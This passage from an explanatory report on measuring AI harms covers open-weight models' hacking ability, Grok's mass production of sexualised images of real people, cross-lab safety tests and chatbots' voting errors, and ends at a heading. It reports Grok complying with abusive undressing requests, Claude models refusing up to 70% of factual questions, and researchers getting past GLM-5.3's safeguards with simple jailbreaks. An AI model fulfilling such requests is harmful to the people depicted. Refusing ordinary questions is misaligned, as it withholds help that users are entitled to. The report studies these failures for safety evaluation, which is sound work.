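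AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up. But a model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models from February 2026, and in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. GPT-5.5, which was less than two months older than GLM-5.2, scored 41%.

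Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in one of 10 runs. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack.

One success in 10 is consistent with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. Other results suggest that K3 was still clearly weaker than the best hosted models. It completed an average of 17 steps of the attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it never achieved arbitrary code execution on the target, while the best models did in about 20 of 41 tasks.

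GLM-5.3 followed in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as strong at building complete attacks without human help, the kind of ability that made Mythos Preview notable. Barry's estimate would put it level with hosted models from before Mythos. Both accounts can be right, since a model can have the same type of ability as Mythos Preview but be less reliable.

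The models' built-in safeguards were weak or inconsistent. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused to develop an attack when the request had no obviously malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such tasks either. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and chose the tests.

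These tests measure only how easily someone can misuse a model by rewording requests, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the downloaded model was safe.

### Tracing harm to a language model

Many of the best-documented cases of harm from language models in 2025 and 2026 involve hosted models. Anthropic detected a Chinese spying campaign that was using Claude Code on its own service. Families suing over suicides could point to conversations with a named chatbot. In both situations, someone had a record connecting the harm to a product.

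Hosting a model lets its developer monitor for misuse. By March 2024, OpenAI had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The public learned of the misuse through this monitoring. OpenAI argued that disrupting the hackers would have been impossible if it had published the weights, because they could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with the company.

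With downloaded models, researchers usually find evidence of altered models rather than of people harmed by them. Casper and colleagues cite open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, and thousands of text models altered to remove safeguards. These findings show that the means of misuse exist, but not how many people have used them to harm anyone, and many people who want a model without refusals have lawful reasons.

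Text is harder to trace than pictures, which investigators can at least collect and check for signs of AI. Tse and colleagues add that users can remove any labelling system built into open weights, so developers can't reliably mark the output.

Exposure is also uncertain. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's first-month downloads from Hugging Face were less than 5% of gpt-oss's. A clean record for Kimi K2 Thinking would therefore be much less reassuring than one for gpt-oss. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

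Much of the use of open-weight models also goes through a host, a company that runs the model for customers. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the 10 most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026. Hosts could keep logs, filter requests and close accounts. A study that treats all use of open-weight models as unmonitored would overstate the difference between the two kinds of release.

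### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 also set off a political argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley by coming close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the US government was considering action against open models. On 24 July, dozens of companies responded with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

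Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI soon signed too, although they mostly sell closed models, and that Anthropic did not. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number of signatories at 235. Many of them had a commercial interest in cheap, widely available models, and Anthropic likewise had a commercial interest in selling access to its own.

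The letter argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and give customers control over their data. On safety, it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix problems in open models. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

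Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but stressed that nobody can withdraw weights after release. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

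Both sides therefore accept that publication is irreversible, and the evidence supports them. OpenAI could withdraw its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss. Irreversibility matters less if few people can run the model, and Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise. They expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

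The best example of open weights helping defenders came from the break-in at Hugging Face that July. The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes it in a letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack with a hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it didn't have to send passwords and other sensitive data to anyone else.

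This is a real drawback of refusals, and incident databases don't record it. Publishing weights isn't necessarily the only solution. OpenAI was already offering verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks, which might have been enough for this job. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and it may have good reasons to keep its data on its own machines. Ng's example supports having a capable open model available more strongly than it supports making every new model open.

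Attackers can benefit from the same models. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Attackers have the advantage here until the software maker speeds up its releases. Amodei worries that an attacker could weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years. This evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology.

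The evidence only partly supports the claim that openness leads to better safeguards. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, but they also list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models.

The letter is right that closed models can fail too, as the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview showed. But Anthropic could still investigate and close accounts.

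Some supporters of open models put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argued that there was little evidence that open models materially increase catastrophic risk, partly because even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That was reasonable in August 2025, when OpenAI published the gpt-oss results, but it is much harder to defend with respect to hacking after the advances of 2026.

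Z.ai seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about its own model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai used the time for safety tests with vetted security partners. Two weeks is a short time for defenders to prepare, since maintainers had been slow to fix the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview found. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the release lent credibility to both sides of the debate.

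### Low counts and more capable models

Current evidence does not show whether publishing the weights of language models has caused more harm than offering them through an API would have. Hosted models account for many of the known cases, but we would expect that even if downloaded models were doing more damage. Tests provide firmer evidence about what the models can do. People with the weights can remove refusals with little loss of the model's abilities, and open models match the best hosted ones at hacking within months.

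A low count of incidents with past models could also be a poor guide to future models, because success at long tasks can rise suddenly. There may have been few incidents only because models weren't yet reliable enough to complete long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has to get each one right the first time. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 95% the figure is 19%, and at 98% it is 52%. Real attacks allow retries and some steps are harder than others, but the pattern is similar.

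Cheaper attempts have a similar effect. AISI estimated that a full-length run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run the weaker DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help attackers most where they can practise in private.

Weights can also become more dangerous after release. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can let it use files and run code by itself. Wallace and colleagues cautioned that better software of this kind might have got better results from gpt-oss than their simple tools did. If someone builds it in 2027, it will work with the copies people downloaded in 2025, and OpenAI won't be able to add a safeguard to those copies.

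## Same-prompt tests and before-and-after comparisons

Incident counts can't show whether hosted or downloadable models do more harm, because the two attract different users and their misuse leaves different evidence. Two research designs remove some of these differences. In a *same-prompt test*, researchers send identical requests to several systems and compare the responses. The researchers are the only users, so it doesn't matter who normally uses each product. They also read every reply, so they don't rely on a victim or journalist to notice the harm. In a *before-and-after comparison*, researchers measure one system before and after its safeguards change. The company is the same both times, so differences between rival labs can't explain the result.

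However, a same-prompt test doesn't measure how many people make such requests, and in a before-and-after comparison, the effects of other events at the same time can look like effects of the safeguard. Researchers used both designs in early 2026 to study image editing by Grok, xAI's chatbot.

### The surge of edited images on X

Users of X, the social network that xAI owns, could tag Grok's account in a public reply and ask it to alter a photo. In late December 2025 X also added an "Edit image" button. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported on 25 December that anyone could use the button on any public image and that the results appeared as replies. The original poster couldn't opt out and wasn't notified. 80 Level's *Twitter/X Now Lets Anyone AI-Edit Your Images, And There's No Opting Out* (2025) noted that people had always been able to download a photo and upload it to an image generator. The button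 reduced this to one click.

Many users asked Grok to undress people, mostly women. Interest surged after Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

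Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify which were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used AI to sort a random sample, counting images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, used a Google model to find people in "minimal attire" and checked 100 images by hand.

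| Study | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 out of 4.6 million | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

Chance can't explain these gaps, since the sampling error for 20,000 random images is less than one percentage point. Most of the disagreement disappears if we count only women. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which reduces that sample's figure from 53% to 43%. The Independent reported that CCDH's total included almost two million images of women, about 43% of 4.6 million. Both figures are close to the Times's 41%.

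CCDH's estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH extrapolated from these to a total of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged people's ages.

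Another researcher, Genevieve Oh, found a higher share in a 24-hour analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that 85% of Grok's images in her analysis were sexualised, or about 6,700 an hour. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

### The January limits

X restricted Grok in two steps. The first, on 8 or 9 January (sources differ), limited image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of users and, as eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery* pointed out, meant X could identify anyone who misused the tool, because subscribers had given it their payment details.

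On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to DW, this applied to paying subscribers too. X also said it would block people from generating such images in places where the law forbids it.

The limits had gaps. Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button the next day. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither step covered Grok's separate app and website.

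The most useful before-and-after comparison is in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January.

Payment alone probably didn't cause this fall, and X had probably begun blocking some requests as well. Verified users (those with a paid subscription) made 22% of the images before the first limit and virtually all of them afterward. Suppose Grok had been making 100 images an hour, 50 of them showing people in minimal attire, and that subscribers carried on exactly as before. Only their 22 images would remain. For the share showing people in minimal attire to fall below 10%, at most two of those 22 could do so, which means at least 48 of the free users' 78 images must have. Subscribers may have behaved better because X knew who they were,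 but the gap between at most 9% for subscribers and over 60% for free users seems too large for that to explain.

If so, the two measures may have been about equally important. In this example, payment cuts the number of images 4.5-fold, from 100 to 22, and the block cuts the share in minimal attire fivefold. Together they reduce such images from 50 an hour to about two.

However, AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, and X announced the block only on the 14th. Based on the announcements alone, a reader would have to attribute almost the whole fall to the payment requirement. A before-and-after comparison requires knowing when a safeguard took effect, and companies often don't publish that date.

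The fad may also have been dying out on its own. Companies tend to act when a scandal is at its worst, and unusually bad situations often improve without help. If interest had halved every four days after Musk's post, requests would have fallen by about 90% by 13 January without any new safeguards. Governments were also opening investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

Daily figures would help to separate these explanations. A fad usually fades gradually, but a filter should produce a sudden drop on the day the company switches it on. Researchers call this design an *interrupted time series*, and it needs enough days of data before the change to show the existing trend.

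### Identical requests to four chatbots

Reuters tried the other design when nine of its reporters tested the Grok chatbot after X had announced its limits. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* reported the test on 3 February, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the full results. The reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They made up stories in which the person hadn't consented, and sometimes added that the person was shy or had survived abuse.

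| Round | Requests | Fulfilled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The reporters sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all.

Grok seems to have improved between the two rounds, but the difference could be due to chance. The usual test compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance tends to produce. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests, and p is the rate for both rounds together (74 out of 98, or 0.755), then

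**z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.144 ÷ 0.0875 = 1.64**

The p-value is about 0.10, meaning that if nothing about Grok or the requests had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of three.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats every request as independent when some were follow-ups. One reporter got a picture of a colleague in a bikini, then asked for more extreme pictures of the same person. If the 98 requests contained only as much information as 49 independent ones, the p-value would be about 0.25.

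Both rounds also took place on or after the day of X's announcement, so a real improvement between them wouldn't measure the effect of the January limits. It might have been a response to Reuters, which had asked the companies for comment five days before the second round. The companies didn't answer Reuters' questions about whether they had changed anything.

The results don't give a clear refusal rate either. Grok failed to fulfil 24 of the 98 requests, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave an error message, didn't respond or produced a picture of somebody else. Grok's refusal rate is 24% if those failures count as refusals and 7% if they don't.

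### What zero successes can show

The perfect scores of the other three chatbots are harder to interpret than they look, because Reuters didn't report how many requests it sent them. If a system refuses all of *n* independent requests, the highest true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result (at the 95% level) is

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For more than about 30 requests, this is close to 3 ÷ n.

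| Requests, all refused | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 55 | 5.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if Reuters sent ChatGPT all 55 requests from the first round, ChatGPT might still fulfil one such request in 20. At that rate, a million requests would produce around 50,000 images.

Showing that ChatGPT is stricter than Grok takes far fewer requests. A system that fulfilled 82% of requests would refuse three in a row less than 1% of the time, and ten in a row about once in 25 million times. Reuters therefore had good evidence that the chatbots differ greatly, but not that the other three never make such images. That limit matters because in a later test with other requests, Gemini refused one but eventually produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months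 After xAI Pledge*.

The test doesn't identify which safeguard caused the refusal. ChatGPT might have refused because of its training, a filter on the request or a check of the uploaded photo, and a user would see much the same message in each case.

### Three per cent of conversations

A month after the limits, researchers at Delft University of Technology studied how people were using Grok on X (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*). Ten research accounts visited Grok's public replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March and collected over two million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041.

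An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05%. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and may have consented. Excluding those 57 lowers the figure to 2.94%.

This figure depends partly on the method. If the team had trusted the AI model, it would have reported 5.3%. The missing pictures could also affect the rate, since X may have removed some of them for breaking its rules. If all 1,436 conversations with missing pictures had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8%.

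The abuse was also concentrated among a few users, with the nine most active of the 839 people responsible for a fifth of the 1,526 conversations. By then only subscribers were supposed to be able to make images through the Grok account, so X presumably had payment details for most of these users. Being identifiable evidently didn't deter them, but it should have made them easy to ban.

### Why 65% minus 3% isn't an effect

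The CCDH and Delft studies measured different things, so comparing their figures does not show that X's limits cut abuse from 65% to 3%.

| | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An image | A conversation in which Grok made an image |
| What counts | Anyone shown in a sexualised way | A user asks Grok to sexualise a real person, and it does |
| Sample | Images posted at the height of the fad | Conversations on Grok's replies page weeks later |
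| Who could make images | Everyone, for nearly the whole period | Subscribers |

An invented example shows how much the first two rows could matter. Suppose Grok makes 100 images in an hour, and 65 are sexualised by CCDH's definition. Of those 65, 25 show people who don't exist, and 10 are holiday photos in which a user only changed the background behind someone in swimwear. Neither group meets the Delft definition. The other 30 are abusive, but they come from just 10 conversations, because each user asked for three versions. If the remaining 70 images each came from a separate conversation, there are 80 conversations in total, and 10 of them (12.5%) are abusive. The two methods therefore give rates of 65% and 12.5% for the same hour, with no change in safeguards.

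Fontana and colleagues had no data from before the limits, and they write that they can't determine whether this kind of abuse increased, decreased or stayed the same. Applying their procedure to images from early January would give a much better comparison.

Other data also suggest that the flood had ended. In late December, at least a quarter of the messages to Grok in Bouchaud's sample asked for an image. In the Delft data, Grok made an image in only 2.5% of conversations. The first figure counts requests and the second counts results, so they aren't quite the same measure either, but a tenfold difference suggests that people were using Grok for images much less.

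A low percentage can still mean a lot of harm. At 3%, a system that produces images in 100,000 conversations a day would sexualise real people in 3,000 of them.

### Refusals, payment, one click and public replies

Grok's image editing differed from ChatGPT's in at least four ways that could have affected how much abuse occurred. It rarely refused requests, it was free at first, it worked on other people's photos with one click, and it published the results.

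The evidence is strongest for refusals, because Reuters sent almost the same requests to Grok and its rivals and got very different responses. The Delft data may also show an effect of X's block. In Bouchaud's analysis of requests from December, "bikini" was among the prominent words. By February and March, only 5% of the abusive conversations involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, while 54% involved some other sexualised outfit, such as the bunny suit in the study's title. We would expect this if a filter caught the best-known request and users found substitutes, though users' tastes may also have changed.

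Requiring payment almost certainly reduced the number of images, because free users had been making 78% of them. It is less clear how much abuse the requirement prevented, since free users could use Grok's own app or website instead.

The effect of the edit button is harder to isolate because X never removed it while leaving everything else unchanged. If PiunikaWeb's date is right, the button was available for six days before the surge, so it wasn't enough to cause the surge by itself. It may still have made the surge much larger once Musk's picture had given people the idea.

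Public posting probably mattered partly because each edited picture appeared under the victim's own post, where the victim's followers could see it and anyone else could learn how to make another. Fontana and colleagues note that people who made such images used to need a tool, a photo, a private place to generate the result and somewhere to publish it. Grok combined all of this in one public reply.

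Public posting also let researchers count the abuse on X, but their estimates leave out what people make in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from outside the public replies on 19 January, and the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*. People who seek out the tool used for those conversations are hardly typical Grok users, so this isn't a rate for the whole product. But the fall on X doesn't mean the total fell, because some of the abuse may have moved to where fewer people, including researchers, would see it.

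A same-prompt test could have separated some of these effects. Researchers could have sent the same set of requests every day through each route (a reply to Grok, the edit button, the app and the website) from both a free and a paid account. A change that appeared only in the free account would have pointed to the paywall. A change in both accounts on one route would probably have meant that X had altered a filter there. The researchers would have needed to use pictures of themselves, as the Reuters reporters did. The test still wouldn't have measured how public posting affected other users.

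### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The most thorough same-prompt tests can be a poor guide to what customers experience. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both switched off or relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) says the aim was to study how the models tend to behave, and cautions against reading the results as rates of real-world misbehaviour.

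Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) summarises Anthropic's half of the tests. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust of the models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more often, including by giving instructions for making drugs. These results are useful evidence about refusal training, but they don't show how often a ChatGPT user would have received those instructions, because OpenAI's outer safeguards would also have applied.

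Identical prompts can also favour one system. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to follow a developer's instruction while a user tried to talk it out of it. Human testers had found the persuasive messages by attacking specific models, and OpenAI then replayed them to the others. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better than o3. OpenAI expected this because the attacks targeted its own models.

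To see how large this bias can be, imagine two models with 100 weaknesses each, 20 of them shared. Testers find 50 of the first model's weaknesses at random and try the same attacks on the second. The first model fails all 50, while the second fails about 10, although it is just as weak. In a fairer test, testers would put equal effort into attacking each model and then try both sets of attacks on both models.

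Grading errors can also skew a comparison. In one test of *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, the Claude models seemed to do worse than o3. After OpenAI accounted for the automated grader's mistakes, the Claude models and o3 performed about the same.

Another set of tests asked factual questions to see how often the models made things up. Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the other 30 wrong, while a second refuses 10 and gets 36 of the other 90 wrong. The first gives a third as many false answers, but both are wrong in 40% of the answers they give. The first is better for someone who looks the answer up after a refusal, but someone with no other source would miss 36 correct answers to avoid 24 wrong ones.

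### Chatbots and voting questions

A test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections ran into a similar problem with safeguards. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and the researchers took their questions word for word from popular Google searches. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or outdated. The share was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

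Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results from the website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). If so, the interface doesn't explain Claude's poor result. Publishing separate error rates for the two interfaces would show whether the results were in fact comparable.

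A model can answer differently through an API than in its consumer version. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that journalists testing chatbots before the 2024 election got inaccurate answers from Meta's and Google's models through the API. When they tried a handful of the same questions on the consumer versions, they consistently got stock replies that weren't very informative but weren't wrong. Researchers like APIs because software can send thousands of requests through them, but a smaller test on the product people use may be more useful for comparing safeguards.

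The definition of an error matters as much here as it did for Grok. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29% of responses to general voting questions in English, about twice the share in the other test, but that figure includes answers that were only incomplete or unclear. Only 12% were inaccurate or outdated, close to the other test's 13.9%. The two groups disagreed about how serious these errors were. ISD thought all of the 12% could mislead a voter, while Gardner reports that only 5.9% of answers could cause someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

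Refusals complicate the ranking further, because a chatbot that refused every question would have an error rate of zero without helping anyone vote. The products refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

### From a refusal rate to a harm rate

The amount of harm depends on how many people make a request, how often the system fulfils it and how much damage each response does. A same-prompt test measures only how often the system fulfils the request.

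ChatGPT was much more accurate than Claude in the voting test. But if a million people asked ChatGPT how to vote and 100,000 asked Claude, then at the test's error rates ChatGPT would give 100,000 wrong or outdated answers and Claude about 33,000. Voters should still prefer ChatGPT on this evidence, since it is less likely to mislead each of them. An election official with time to contact only one company might reasonably choose OpenAI.

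The number of deliberately harmful requests a chatbot receives also depends on its safeguard, since people with harmful aims prefer chatbots that rarely refuse. These people can also repeat a request after a refusal. A test that sends each request once might find that a system refuses 90% of them, but someone who makes ten independent attempts would still have about a 65% chance of getting the picture they wanted.

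## Changes forced on labs from outside

X limited Grok in January 2026 at the height of a scandal, when misuse might soon have fallen anyway, so any drop afterward would be hard to attribute to the limits. Changes forced by a leak, a new law or a government block can avoid this problem, because the lab doesn't pick the date.

A study of car theft shows how useful a change forced from outside can be. After a terrorist attack on the AMIA, a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires, police began guarding institutions that might be targets. The economists Di Tella and Schargrodsky compared car thefts on the guarded blocks with thefts on other blocks, before and after the guards arrived. The police chose where to send guards because they feared terrorism. If they had chosen the blocks where theft was worst, the comparison would have mixed up the effect of the guards with the reason for sending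 them. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) re-analyses the study's data, which cover 876 blocks.

A change from outside the lab can still be badly timed for research. A regulator who blocks a chatbot in the worst week of a scandal creates the same problem as a company that adds a filter that week. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show mathematically how the validity of comparing a treated group with an untreated one depends on why only one was treated. For AI, the main thing to check is whether whatever set the date of the change also affected the amount of harm.

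### A time series around the date

The simplest way to analyse such a change is with an interrupted time series. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. The data cover 59 months of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies, including 36 months from before the ban. Admissions after the ban were about 11% lower than expected from the earlier trend.

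The model, in the form that Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected in 2020, is

**Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X**

Y is the outcome at time T, and T₀ is the date of the change. X is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the existing trend. β₂ is the jump at T₀, and β₃ is the change in slope after it. Researchers should decide before looking at the data whether they expect a jump, a new slope or both, because otherwise they can pick whichever happens to fit.

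Other events can still confound the result. Italian hospitals, for example, had been introducing a new blood test for heart attacks. Researchers can address this by adding a comparison group and by checking whether the effect reverses when the measure ends.

### Difference-in-differences

*Difference-in-differences* uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the change. For example, if a regulator orders an image generator to add a filter in one country but it stays unfiltered in a neighbouring country, the neighbouring country can serve as the comparison group.

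| Fake images reported per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the filter | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Neighbouring country | 100 | 120 | +20 |

**Effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the comparison group) = −50 − 20 = −70**

The method compares changes instead of levels, so it doesn't matter that the first country started with twice as many fakes. It does assume *parallel trends*, meaning that without the filter both countries would have changed by the same amount. If so, the first country would have reached 220 fakes a month without the filter, and the filter prevented 70 of them.

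Nobody can fully test this assumption because nobody can observe what would have happened in the first country without the filter. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the change. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) points out that this is impossible with only one earlier observation. Even a long parallel history does not guarantee that the assumption holds, according to *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025).

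The answer can also depend on whether one measures the change in numbers or percentages, as *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains. This is a serious problem for AI because its use is growing so fast. Suppose fakes rise from 200 to 300 in the country with the filter and from 50 to 100 in its neighbour. In numbers, fakes rose by 50 more in the country with the filter, so the filter seems to have made things worse. In percentages, fakes doubled in the neighbour, so without the filter they should have reached 400 in the first country, and the filter seems to have prevented a quarter of the fakes.

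Displacement causes a different error. In the table, suppose people whom the filter blocked made all 20 of the neighbour's extra fakes, for instance by pretending to be in that country. The filter then prevented 50 fakes in the first country but only 30 overall, not 70. Car thieves can also move to nearby streets, so the re-analysis of the Buenos Aires data treats blocks more than two away from a guard as the cleanest comparison. For ChatGPT, it is hard to say what would be far enough removed to serve as a similar comparison.

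Between 2023 and 2026, at least five outside changes affected who could use an AI system or share what it made.

| Change | What set the date | Duration | What researchers or observers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of Meta's Llama, March 2023 | Whoever leaked it | Permanent | Little beyond the model's spread |
| Italy's block of ChatGPT, April 2023 | A privacy regulator | About four weeks | Programmers' output and attempts to get round the block |
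| Three national blocks on Grok, January 2026 | The scandal itself | One to three weeks | Apparently nothing |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A report of a way round Fable's safeguards | 18 days for Fable | Traffic on one marketplace |
| US law on intimate images and the closure of a deepfake site, spring 2025 | Congress and a service provider | Permanent | Posts on three forums |

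### The Llama leak

Meta announced its language model Llama in February 2023 and let researchers apply for access. About a week later, someone leaked the weights on the forum 4chan, according to *Meta's LLaMA leak* in The Decoder.

In June 2023, members of a U.S. Senate technology subcommittee wrote to Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, that they were worried about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment (U.S. Senate, 2023). Soon after the leak, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* noted that many experts expected a wave of scams and disinformation, but it was more sceptical because slightly weaker models had been free to download for years with almost no documented misuse.

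The early accounts document how the technology spread more than whom it harmed. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of Llama they had trained to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. Three months after the leak, the senators were still writing about the "potential" for misuse.

Even a careful count of scams would have been hard to interpret. The leak removed Meta's vetting, let people retrain the model, and let them use it where no company could see them, all on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Google opened Bard that month, so any of the three could have caused a rise in machine-written spam. The leak also reached every country at once, so there was no comparison group.

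Meta didn't choose when the LLaMA weights leaked, but they leaked so soon after the announcement that researchers have only about a week of restricted access to use as the "before" period. The leak of Stable Diffusion had a similar problem. Because nobody can take the weights back, researchers will never see what happens when access ends.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

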